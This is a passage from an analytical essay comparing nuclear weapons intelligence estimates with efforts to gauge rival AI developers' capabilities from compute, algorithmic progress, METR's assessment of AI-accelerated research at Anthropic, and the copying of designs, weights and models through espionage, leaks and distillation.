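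This reading is fair, because a small, cheap model counts toward "most" as much as a flagship does. It matters to anyone who wants to know what the best model requires. But the statement covers some models that were at the frontier when Anthropic released them, and a model can concern a rival without being the strongest.

Nesov also gives an example of effective compute. Suppose Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and methods available later in 2026 are three times as efficient. Anthropic could then train an equally good model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, but if they are about right, a model that exceeded the 10²⁶ line when it was new could be matched within months by one trained at the line. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limits on its own pace of research.

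#### Why outsiders had estimated higher

Nesov had estimated that Anthropic trained the first version of Opus 4 with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the announcement, Nesov checked what could have been wrong with that estimate. The table compares the two sets of assumptions. The compute in the last column comes from the rule of six operations per weight per token.

| | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
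|---|---|---|
| Weights active for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active weight | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| H100s needed | 50,000 | 25,000 |

Nesov inferred the model's size from what it would cost Anthropic to serve customers, assuming that the chips achieved 60 to 70 percent of their maximum performance. If they achieve only about 40 percent, a smaller model costs just as much to run, so the same prices and profit margins imply fewer weights. A model with fewer weights needs less training text, and Nesov now also assumes less text per weight. Together these changes cut the estimated training compute to about a quarter of the earlier figure.

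The number of chips falls only by half, because an H100 takes about twice as long for each 16-bit operation. An outsider who knew the number of chips and assumed 8-bit operations would therefore have overestimated the compute by a factor of two.

Nesov chose the revised assumptions to fit the new figure, so they may be wrong too. But they show that several reasonable guesses, each off by less than a factor of two or so, can together produce an estimate four times too high, even if the count of Anthropic's chips is right.

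For someone estimating a rival's progress, the dangerous error is to overestimate the compute behind a good model, and so underestimate how much its developer gets from each operation. If they then use that figure to decide what a rival would need, they will overestimate the requirement and conclude that the rival is further behind than it is. backslashN drew a similar lesson for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need, which the disclosure doesn't settle.

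The figure also matters for the AI safety laws in California and New York, which both use 10²⁶ FLOP to help define the models they cover. McCandlish said that such a threshold, used alone, could miss some highly capable models, and Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. About 3,200 of the example's chips could reach that in 90 days. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, which makes it harder to dismiss the disclosure as self-serving.

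#### What the rest of the chips are for

Despite these figures, Anthropic needs many chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 32,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $170 million, less than 2 percent of that quarter's spending.

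Much of the remainder goes to serving customers. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because developers need it for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for reinforcement learning. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they divide their compute among such uses, and gave a snapshot of how Anthropic divides its own. An analyst could use these figures to replace one of the loosest guesses in the calculation, but only for companies that choose to publish them.

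Experiments matter most here, because they are how developers find better algorithms. Researchers propose changes, and chips test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process, taken from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work by AI systems. Progress speeds up by about 46 percent if a company doubles its research labor alone, by about 37 percent if it doubles its research chips alone, and by 100 percent if it doubles both. The exponents are rough estimates, but in any model of this kind, A depends partly on the chips a company has had for research. A company with a large stock of chips is therefore likely to improve its methods faster than an equally talented company with a small stock, even if both train their best models with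 the same amount of compute.

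## How far and how fast design and algorithms can improve

Between 1945 and the early 1960s, American designers increased the yield of a warhead of a given weight by a factor of more than a thousand. Yield per unit of weight has hardly changed since. AI developers are still improving their methods quickly, with estimates ranging from about 2 times to 60 times a year. An outsider who uses an old conversion factor to estimate a program's capability from its fissile material or chips needs to know how wrong that factor can become and how soon.

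### Yield for a given weight since 1945

A historian can track progress in weapon design by dividing each warhead's yield by its total weight, which doesn't require knowing what is inside. *Kilotons per kilogram* (Wellerstein, 2013) does this for American weapons using published figures. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons and weighed 4,400 kilograms, or 0.003 kilotons per kilogram. The Nagasaki bomb's ratio was only slightly higher, at 0.004.

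Only about 1.3 percent of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb split, compared with about 15 percent of the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. Yield per kilogram of fissile material measures how much explosive power a state can get from its stock, while yield per kilogram of warhead measures how much a missile or aircraft can deliver. A new design can improve one without improving the other.

The weapon designer Theodore Taylor, whom Wellerstein quotes, wrote in 1987 that pure fission warheads had reached about 0.1 kilotons per kilogram and thermonuclear ones about 6. The American weapon with the highest yield-to-weight ratio was the 25-megaton Mk-41, which entered service around 1960. If it came close to Taylor's thermonuclear figure, the ratio had risen roughly 1,500-fold in 15 years, or by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

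High yield-to-weight ratios are easier to reach in very large bombs like the Mk-41. Designers took longer to make warheads of a few hundred kilotons light enough for one missile to carry several. Every American weapon that yields between 100 kilotons and a megaton and weighs under 1,000 kilograms dates from after 1962. IPFM's *Design of a modern thermonuclear weapon* puts a typical modern warhead at about one kilogram per kiloton of yield, compared with 300 kilograms per kiloton in 1945, which is about a 300-fold gain.

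The weapons now in the American stockpile have ratios between 0.1 and 3, below the record from around 1960. One reason is that designers had little room left for improvement. Taylor thought American weapons had probably come close to the practical limit, because a weapon blows itself apart before all of its material can react.

The armed forces also had less use for enormous yields once more accurate missiles could destroy a target with a smaller explosion. The Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba released 50 megatons in 1961, but the largest warhead the United States deploys today has a yield of 1.2 megatons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021). In 1962 American officials thought they might be able to build a 50-megaton weapon that weighed only 4,500 kilograms, or 11 kilotons per kilogram, nearly twice the record of 6. They never built it, so the ratio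 levelled off partly by choice and partly because of technical limits, and a determined state could conceivably beat the record.

### The physical ceiling on fission

Physics sets a hard limit on the energy any design can get from fission. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 17 kilotons. For plutonium, the figure is about 19.

An outsider can use this to bound the effect of unknown design skill. North Korea's estimated 40 kilograms of plutonium would release about 760 kilotons if every atom split, and about 115 kilotons at the efficiency of the Nagasaki bomb. An analyst who assumes 1945 efficiency could therefore underestimate the total fission yield by a factor of seven at most, however good the designers are. By the two-thirds rule, that is less than a factor of four in the area destroyed. North Korea could spread its plutonium over more but weaker warheads,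 which would make an estimate of warhead numbers too low, but the total fission yield would stay below 760 kilotons.

The bound is much looser for two-stage weapons, since they get much of their energy from materials outside the counted stock. Weight sets the useful limit for these weapons. Fusion fuel releases at most about 50 kilotons per kilogram, and Taylor's practical limit is about 6. A missile that can carry 1,000 kilograms therefore can't deliver much more than 6 megatons unless its owner has a more efficient design than any known, and no design would let it deliver more than about 50 megatons. These limits are loose, but an outsider can calculate them without spying.

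Nobody has derived an equivalent limit for AI. There must be some best possible use of a given amount of computation, but no one knows how far today's methods are from it, so an analyst can't say that a rival's algorithms are at most seven times better than assumed.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Without a ceiling, analysts have to go by the rate of improvement. The best-known early estimate came from Ho and colleagues in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to the size, training data and performance of hundreds of language models to work out how much less compute a later model needed to match an earlier one. They found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, so methods became nearly 3 times as efficient each year and about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

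*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month figure with two seemingly similar estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed a factor of about 4 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examined the price of running models and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. A fall in the cost of running a model is different from a fall in the compute needed to train it, so the estimates agree less than they seem to. The cost of running a model does matter for estimating how many copies of it a rival's chips can run.

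*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put models that had taken different tests on a common scale. Its efficiency estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI opinion piece that surveys the literature, gives a current guess of about a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. Unlike most earlier estimates, this one is meant to include work done after pretraining.

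At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a range of 16 to 60 times per year. It estimates how quickly the least compute needed to reach a given score has fallen. That is close to what a monitor needs to know about a latecomer trying to match last year's best model, but the method relies on a few data points for each score. Epoch AI gives an example of how misleading so few points can be. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and the two performed similarly, though GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be more than 200 million times.

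The Epoch AI survey also admits that one of the statistical models, from a paper its author worked on, assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is "clearly false". Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower. An outsider who compares two rivals by their chips alone makes the same assumption.

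### What experiments could explain

All of these estimates work backward from finished models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment.

Researchers began with a small modern language model and replaced its components, one at a time, with older versions. These included the procedure that adjusts the weights and the way the model keeps track of word order. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a combined gain of 21.7 times over a design from before 2017, but the changes tested together gave only 7.9 times.

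They then added published estimates for three things they had not tested: mixture of experts, better training data and better ways of dividing text into tokens. The total came to about 76 times, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that the benefit grows with the amount of training compute. They define the gain from a new method at a given scale as

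gain at C = C ÷ (compute the new method needs to match the old method trained with C)

If an algorithmic improvement gives the same gain at every amount of training compute, it helps a small developer as much as a large one. To test this, researchers trained models at a range of sizes using two designs. The LSTM, the older design, reads text one token after another. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and the basis of today's language models, can relate all the tokens in a passage to one another at once. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy target for the loss, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

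Extended to a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the transformer accounts for a gain of 352 times. A second scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided their compute between larger models and more text. Developers who followed an influential rule from 2020 used too little text, and the mistake became costlier as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the rule that replaced it in 2022 was worth 3.7 times at that budget. Everything else they could account for was worth 2.6 times:

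352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The paper gives an improvement of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it. The figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger, and better data or innovations the paper left out might explain the difference.

Measured progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. An analyst who multiplies a rival's compute by "3 times a year" is therefore using a number that may mostly reflect growth in compute.

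The weak point is the extrapolation, because the researchers ran their LSTM experiments with less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP and extended the trend across five orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the slopes they measured, and that better tuning of the LSTM might narrow the gap. They also covered innovations only through 2023, which leaves out reasoning models.

The Epoch AI survey calls the result persuasive but not conclusive, and suggests that better training data also explains much of the progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and training examples that other models write. In the year before the survey, models improved without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than methods that need a larger scale to be useful.

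### Whether scale dependence favors chip counting

If the best ideas pay off only in large training runs, a small hidden project gains less from them, and a count of chips is a better guide than it would otherwise be. Davidson's made-up improvement, which is worth 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵, shows the effect. A developer at the higher level has 100,000 times as much compute as one at the lower level. Once both adopt the improvement, the gap in effective compute is

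100,000 × 4 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 360,000

The chip count still ranks the two programs correctly, and if anything understates the leader's advantage. According to Gundlach and colleagues, total algorithmic progress since 2012 at a scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to ten years of better hardware.

A small project would also have trouble finding such improvements, because they show little benefit in small tests and some might even make a small model worse.

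This helps monitors, but less than it seems to, because "small" in these experiments means extremely small. One of the chips in the earlier example performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in 25 seconds, and four of them could complete the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about 90 days. In the same time, a hidden project with 1,000 chips could use about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is far above the scale at which the transformer already gave a gain of hundreds of times, so the project would have nearly all the historical gains. Monitors need to know whether the gains from the newest ideas keep growing between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, but the experiments stop far below that range.

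#### Davidson's reply

Davidson examined scale dependence for a different reason. He wanted to know whether AI systems that did AI research could improve themselves very quickly while the stock of chips stayed the same. Some people had argued that they couldn't, since past progress depended on ever larger training runs. Whether such a runaway happens depends, in many models of it, on this ratio:

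r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is high enough, each round of improvement speeds up the next. Scale dependence makes past estimates of r too high, because part of the measured growth in efficiency came from added compute. Davidson agrees but thinks the correction is small.

In his example, which again uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it would train a model with the 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ FLOP. If matching that smaller model with 2025 methods takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the corrected gain is 2.5 times, which means the original figure was a third too high.

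Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months. If so, compute grows for only a few months before each new method becomes part of the baseline, which limits how much that growth can inflate the method's measured benefit. The overstatement for the whole year would fall to about 7 percent if the company in his example measured every quarter, and if compute grew and methods improved at steady rates.

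Even if Davidson is right, a very small project would still be at a disadvantage, because it is behind by a factor of thousands rather than by one year's growth. But his argument weakens the hope that freezing the number of chips would by itself stop algorithmic progress at the leading companies. He asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

### Whether finding better algorithms takes many chips

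Discovering an algorithmic improvement may take a lot of compute, even if using it takes no extra. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Developers have to run large tests to find out which ones fail. Some ideas also don't help until models are large enough. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

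The best recent evidence on how much research depends on chips comes from one company.

#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, a METR team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

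METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic's move to large-scale reinforcement learning explains some of the earlier acceleration.

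The speed-up could be between 1.1 and 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the test results. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. It also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

People outside Anthropic would have had trouble seeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

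METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, Anthropic knows things about its own conversion factor that would help a rival improve, much like a nuclear state that classifies how much material its warheads need. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

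The cause of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided the increase plausibly comes from AI and not from more compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thought in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

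#### The argument that compute still limits research

Tadepalli accepts that research at Anthropic has sped up but disputes how much of the speed-up is due to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives the company good reason to buy more chips. He puts AI's share of the speed-up below 50 percent after accounting for that growth in research compute.

METR's finding concerns training compute, which goes into the models themselves, so it doesn't address the argument about research compute, which goes into experiments. In the model that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, a company that increased only its research labor would need about 3.5 times as much of it to double its pace. If the company doubled both research labor and research compute, compute would account for 45 percent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale.

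According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023. But much of that compute serves customers, and spending was already growing quickly before the speed-up. If good ideas get harder to find over time, a company may need more research compute every year just to keep its old pace. Tadepalli's argument therefore depends on how fast research compute has grown, which outsiders can't see.

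METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The Epoch AI survey is more skeptical. It expects compute to be a strong constraint and gives only about a 15 percent chance that automated research would ever produce five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. It also allows that AI researchers might get around the constraint by finding many improvements that work at any scale, or by producing better training data.

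Tadepalli seems right that a company can't turn cheap AI labor into better algorithms without chips to test them on. So a chip count still helps in judging which rival is likely to improve its methods faster, but not how much faster. Two companies with the same research chips could progress at different speeds if one has much better AI to direct the experiments.

### How quickly a count goes stale

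An analyst may count a stock correctly and keep using last year's conversion factor. If methods improve by a constant factor *g* each year, the time until the estimate of output per unit is off by a factor of two is

months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g*

The table applies this to the rates above, assuming that the rival keeps up with the best methods and that the rate stays constant. The nuclear rows use yield per kilogram of warhead because public histories don't give a comparable series for yield per kilogram of fissile material.

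| Field and source of the rate | Yearly improvement | Time until off by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| American warheads, 1945 to about 1960 | 1.6× | 17 months |
| American warheads since the 1960s | About none | No fixed time |
| AI, Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 11 months |
| AI, Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 8 months |
| AI, Epoch AI survey's best guess | 10× | 4 months |
| AI, top of MIRI's range | 60× | 2 months |

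The nuclear figures apply better to an established power than to a new one. A state that has just tested its first device may repeat in a few years the progress that took the United States fifteen. China went from its first test to a three-megaton explosion in 32 months. An outsider should often revise the yield assumed for a new program, but can keep the same estimate for decades once the state has mastered compact thermonuclear warheads.

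In AI, the established leaders are changing their methods fastest. METR's figure is based on test scores, so it doesn't convert directly into efficiency. But if the pace of efficiency growth had also doubled, 2.8 times a year would become about 8, and an estimate would be off by a factor of two in four months instead of eight. Even without that acceleration, the Epoch AI author's best guess implies that a training run that needs 32,000 chips one January would need 3,200 the next, with an uncertainty range of 640 to 16,000.

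## Copying weapon designs, algorithms and trained models

An outsider who updates a rival's conversion factor every year assumes that the rival keeps up with the best methods. Whether it does depends partly on how much it can copy. It might copy only an idea, such as the knowledge that an approach works, or it might get the full method with the details needed to make it work, or even the finished product.

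| Copied item | What a nuclear program still needs | What an AI developer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A working design, skilled makers and fissile material | The details of the method, skilled engineers, and chips for experiments and training |
| Full working method | Skilled makers and fissile material | Skilled engineers and chips for training |
| Finished product | New fissile material for every copy | Enough chips to run the model |

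When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it said that it had used reinforcement learning but kept the details secret, so other developers had only the idea. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on the method behind its own reasoning model, R1, and released the model's weights, which gave other developers a method and a trained model as well.

DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, which it reported training on 2,048 Nvidia chips for about two months. A developer with only the R1 paper needed a similar base model, and so a similar number of chips. Someone who downloaded the weights needed far fewer, because at one byte per weight, R1's 671 billion weights fit on nine H100s.

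Unlike a downloaded model, a stolen warhead can't be copied without more fissile material.

### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos as a member of the British team and passed what he learned to Soviet intelligence. The Soviet Union therefore had detailed information about a bomb that worked.

Estimates of how much time this saved agree fairly well. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years, according to a newspaper report of the time, *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts a later interview in which Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the first Soviet bomb, said one or two years at most. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years.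 The near agreement between Dean and Flerov is reassuring, because an American official might have wanted to exaggerate the damage and a Soviet scientist to understate it.

In the 1990s some former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that the Soviet bomb had succeeded because of their information. The scientists were angry and published the secret record to show what they had done themselves. They agreed that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but said that it had left them many questions to answer.

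The Soviet Union also had to make its own plutonium. According to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the program was slowed most by a shortage of uranium, run-down heavy industry and the demands of the civilian economy. The physics was fairly easy by comparison, and Soviet scientists had started on it during the war. If the supply of material determined how long the program took, even a perfect copy of the American design could not have saved many years.

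The spying helps explain why American forecasts were wrong. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date for a Soviet test and mid-1953 the most probable. The test took place in August 1949. If Fuchs saved the Soviet Union one to two years, it would have tested between August 1950 and August 1951 without him. That is after the CIA's earliest date but still two to three years before its most probable one.

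The rest of the error came from misjudging what the Soviet Union could produce. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, told Congress that a Soviet bomb could take up to 20 years. In public he cited weak Soviet industry and poor engineers. He also knew that an organization he controlled had secretly bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium. But uranium turned out to be reasonably plentiful once people looked for it, and Stalin was willing to impose enormous hardship to get it and build the industry. An estimate based on known uranium would have failed for the same reason as the American estimate of China's material in 1964.

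Gordin also points out that no country has since built a bomb faster than the three and a half years it took the United States. Scientists in every later program knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and some had stolen or donated designs. Not all of these countries were in a hurry, but the record suggests that copying a design saves less time than one might expect when a country still has to make the fissile material.

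### The Khan network's documents

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear official, ran a secret network that sold enrichment technology to Libya and other customers. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also gave Libya documents on designing and manufacturing a nuclear weapon, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Libya said it had never worked on a weapon. IAEA inspectors found no sign of such work and concluded that Libya lacked the ability to design or make weapon components.

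The documents therefore seem to have had no effect on Libya's timeline. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Libya gave up its program in December 2003, about two years after receiving them, and had not produced any enriched uranium. Even excellent weapon designers could have done little in that position.

Libya's attempts at enrichment show more about the limits of copying. A foreign expert helped Libyan technicians with centrifuges from the early 1980s until 1992, and by Libya's account they never got one to work. In 1997 the network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and Libya tested a single machine successfully only in 2000. It later ordered 10,000 of a newer model but received only incomplete sets of parts. Over two decades Libya had money, an expert's help and a willing supplier, but it still did not acquire the means to produce fissile material.

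Investigators were more worried about files that Swiss authorities seized in 2004 from the Tinner family, Swiss nationals whom they suspected of working for the network. *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, by Crail, reports that the files included digital copies of a more advanced weapon design, believed to be Pakistani. The design was more compact than the one found in Libya, and Crail writes that it might considerably shorten the time a state needed to develop a warhead for a ballistic missile. Pakistan denied that the Tinners had had access to its designs. Khan confessed in 2004 to selling nuclear technology but later said that the government had forced him to confess.

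The Swiss government had the files destroyed under IAEA supervision, saying it wanted to keep them from terrorists. But the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, said investigators had reportedly also found the design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. Nobody could say whether Iran or North Korea had a copy. An analyst who asks whether North Korea can fit a warhead to its missiles has to allow for the possibility that it has the design.

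### Whether designs are useful without the people who made them

Libya's difficulties fit a well-known argument about nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of weapons programs and designers' recollections to argue that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by doing and can't fully write down. In a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they contrast this with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, store in a file and send to a stranger.

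MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) conclude that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons and no new generation of designers learned from the old one, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. A state that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of what its predecessors knew, even if it still had the blueprints. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge in a plan for disarmament that states could not easily reverse.

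Some of the best evidence comes from the United States. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for the CIA's journal, reports that the national laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapon designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the country had only about 50 people at that level. When it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, the staff had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed, one with an explosion too weak to bring down the test tower.

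Dennis also cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. He believes that even with the uranium, this hardly sped up Pakistan's program, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the weapon. The case is suggestive, but Pakistan did not test until 1998, and outsiders don't know when it could first assemble a weapon.

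#### Objections to the argument

In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons for a secret project called the Nth Country Experiment, and asked them to produce a credible weapon design from unclassified information. They produced one on paper, as Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument can still hold, because the three never had to build anything, and making the parts requires additional skills. But the experiment shows that newcomers can work out much of a design without an experienced teacher.

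The Livermore failures are also weaker evidence that tacit knowledge is a major obstacle than they seem, because, as Dennis acknowledges, the new laboratory was deliberately trying designs quite unlike those of Los Alamos. A program that only copied a proven weapon would have had an easier task. The first tests of the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all worked, which is hard to explain if tacit knowledge is as great an obstacle as those failures suggest.

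Dennis attributes the four years the Soviet program took after 1945 partly to the need to reinvent American skills, while Gordin attributes the delay mainly to constraints on uranium and industry. Gordin's explanation seems better, because the scientists' main tasks were well under way before the country had enough material. Britain also fits the tacit knowledge argument poorly. It employed Fuchs and others who had worked at Los Alamos after the war, but it started later and spent less than the Soviet Union, and first tested a bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union did.

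Skills can also become routine. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory needed a technician with an unusual gift for making it work, but laboratories now buy a machine instead. Dennis thinks that technology often replaces tacit knowledge, so a skill that kept a weapon out of reach in 1950 may not do so today.

He himself concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail at first, but doesn't stop it. He is probably right. In most known cases, producing the fissile material took so long that the designers had time to learn, so an outsider estimating when a rival will have its first bomb loses little accuracy by concentrating on the material. Skill matters more after the first bomb, when a state tries to make its warheads smaller and more powerful.

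### How AI methods and model weights spread

AI researchers have published many of their most important methods in full, including the transformer in 2017. The leading companies publish much less now, but methods can still spread when employees change jobs. Kaplan and McCandlish both worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before they helped found Anthropic, and in 2026 they disclosed details of how Anthropic trains its models.

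Governments have found it easier to restrict nuclear knowledge than AI knowledge. Dean thought that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and they faced prison if they passed on its secrets. An AI researcher who moves to a competitor may have to leave the code behind but still remembers which experiments failed. Companies evidently value such knowledge. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, though such offers also pay for future work.

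Model weights can spread against their owner's wishes. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Hendrycks and colleagues treat protecting weights as part of nonproliferation, alongside tracking chips. They consider known software flaws manageable because engineers can patch them. They see no simple fix for disloyal insiders, including people who leak out of conviction, as Fuchs did. They also see no simple fix for security rules that hinder research.

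Nuclear inspectors mainly look for missing material, and that method would not detect the theft of a model's weights. If someone removes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, the store holds 8 kilograms less. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory of the owner's files would show no change. The copy may fit on a portable drive, and counting the thief's chips would not reveal it either.

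### The 2026 disputes over distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, gives a developer some of the other model's abilities without its weights, so it falls between copying a method and copying a product. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It called distillation a legitimate method that companies routinely apply to their own models, but objected that these developers had broken its terms of use and regional restrictions to gain abilities quickly and cheaply.

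In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of, according to a letter that Reuters saw and that Chen and Zhang (2026) describe in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, replied that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to hold back its competitors.

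In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had covertly distilled American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build its Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside experts called the accusation political and pointed to the lack of evidence. Some added that nobody owns the copyright to a model's outputs.

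Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's outputs after Fable was publicly released. It doesn't address the claims about other American models, including what Anthropic claimed in February. The copyright point is about whether the practice is legal, not how Moonshot got its results.

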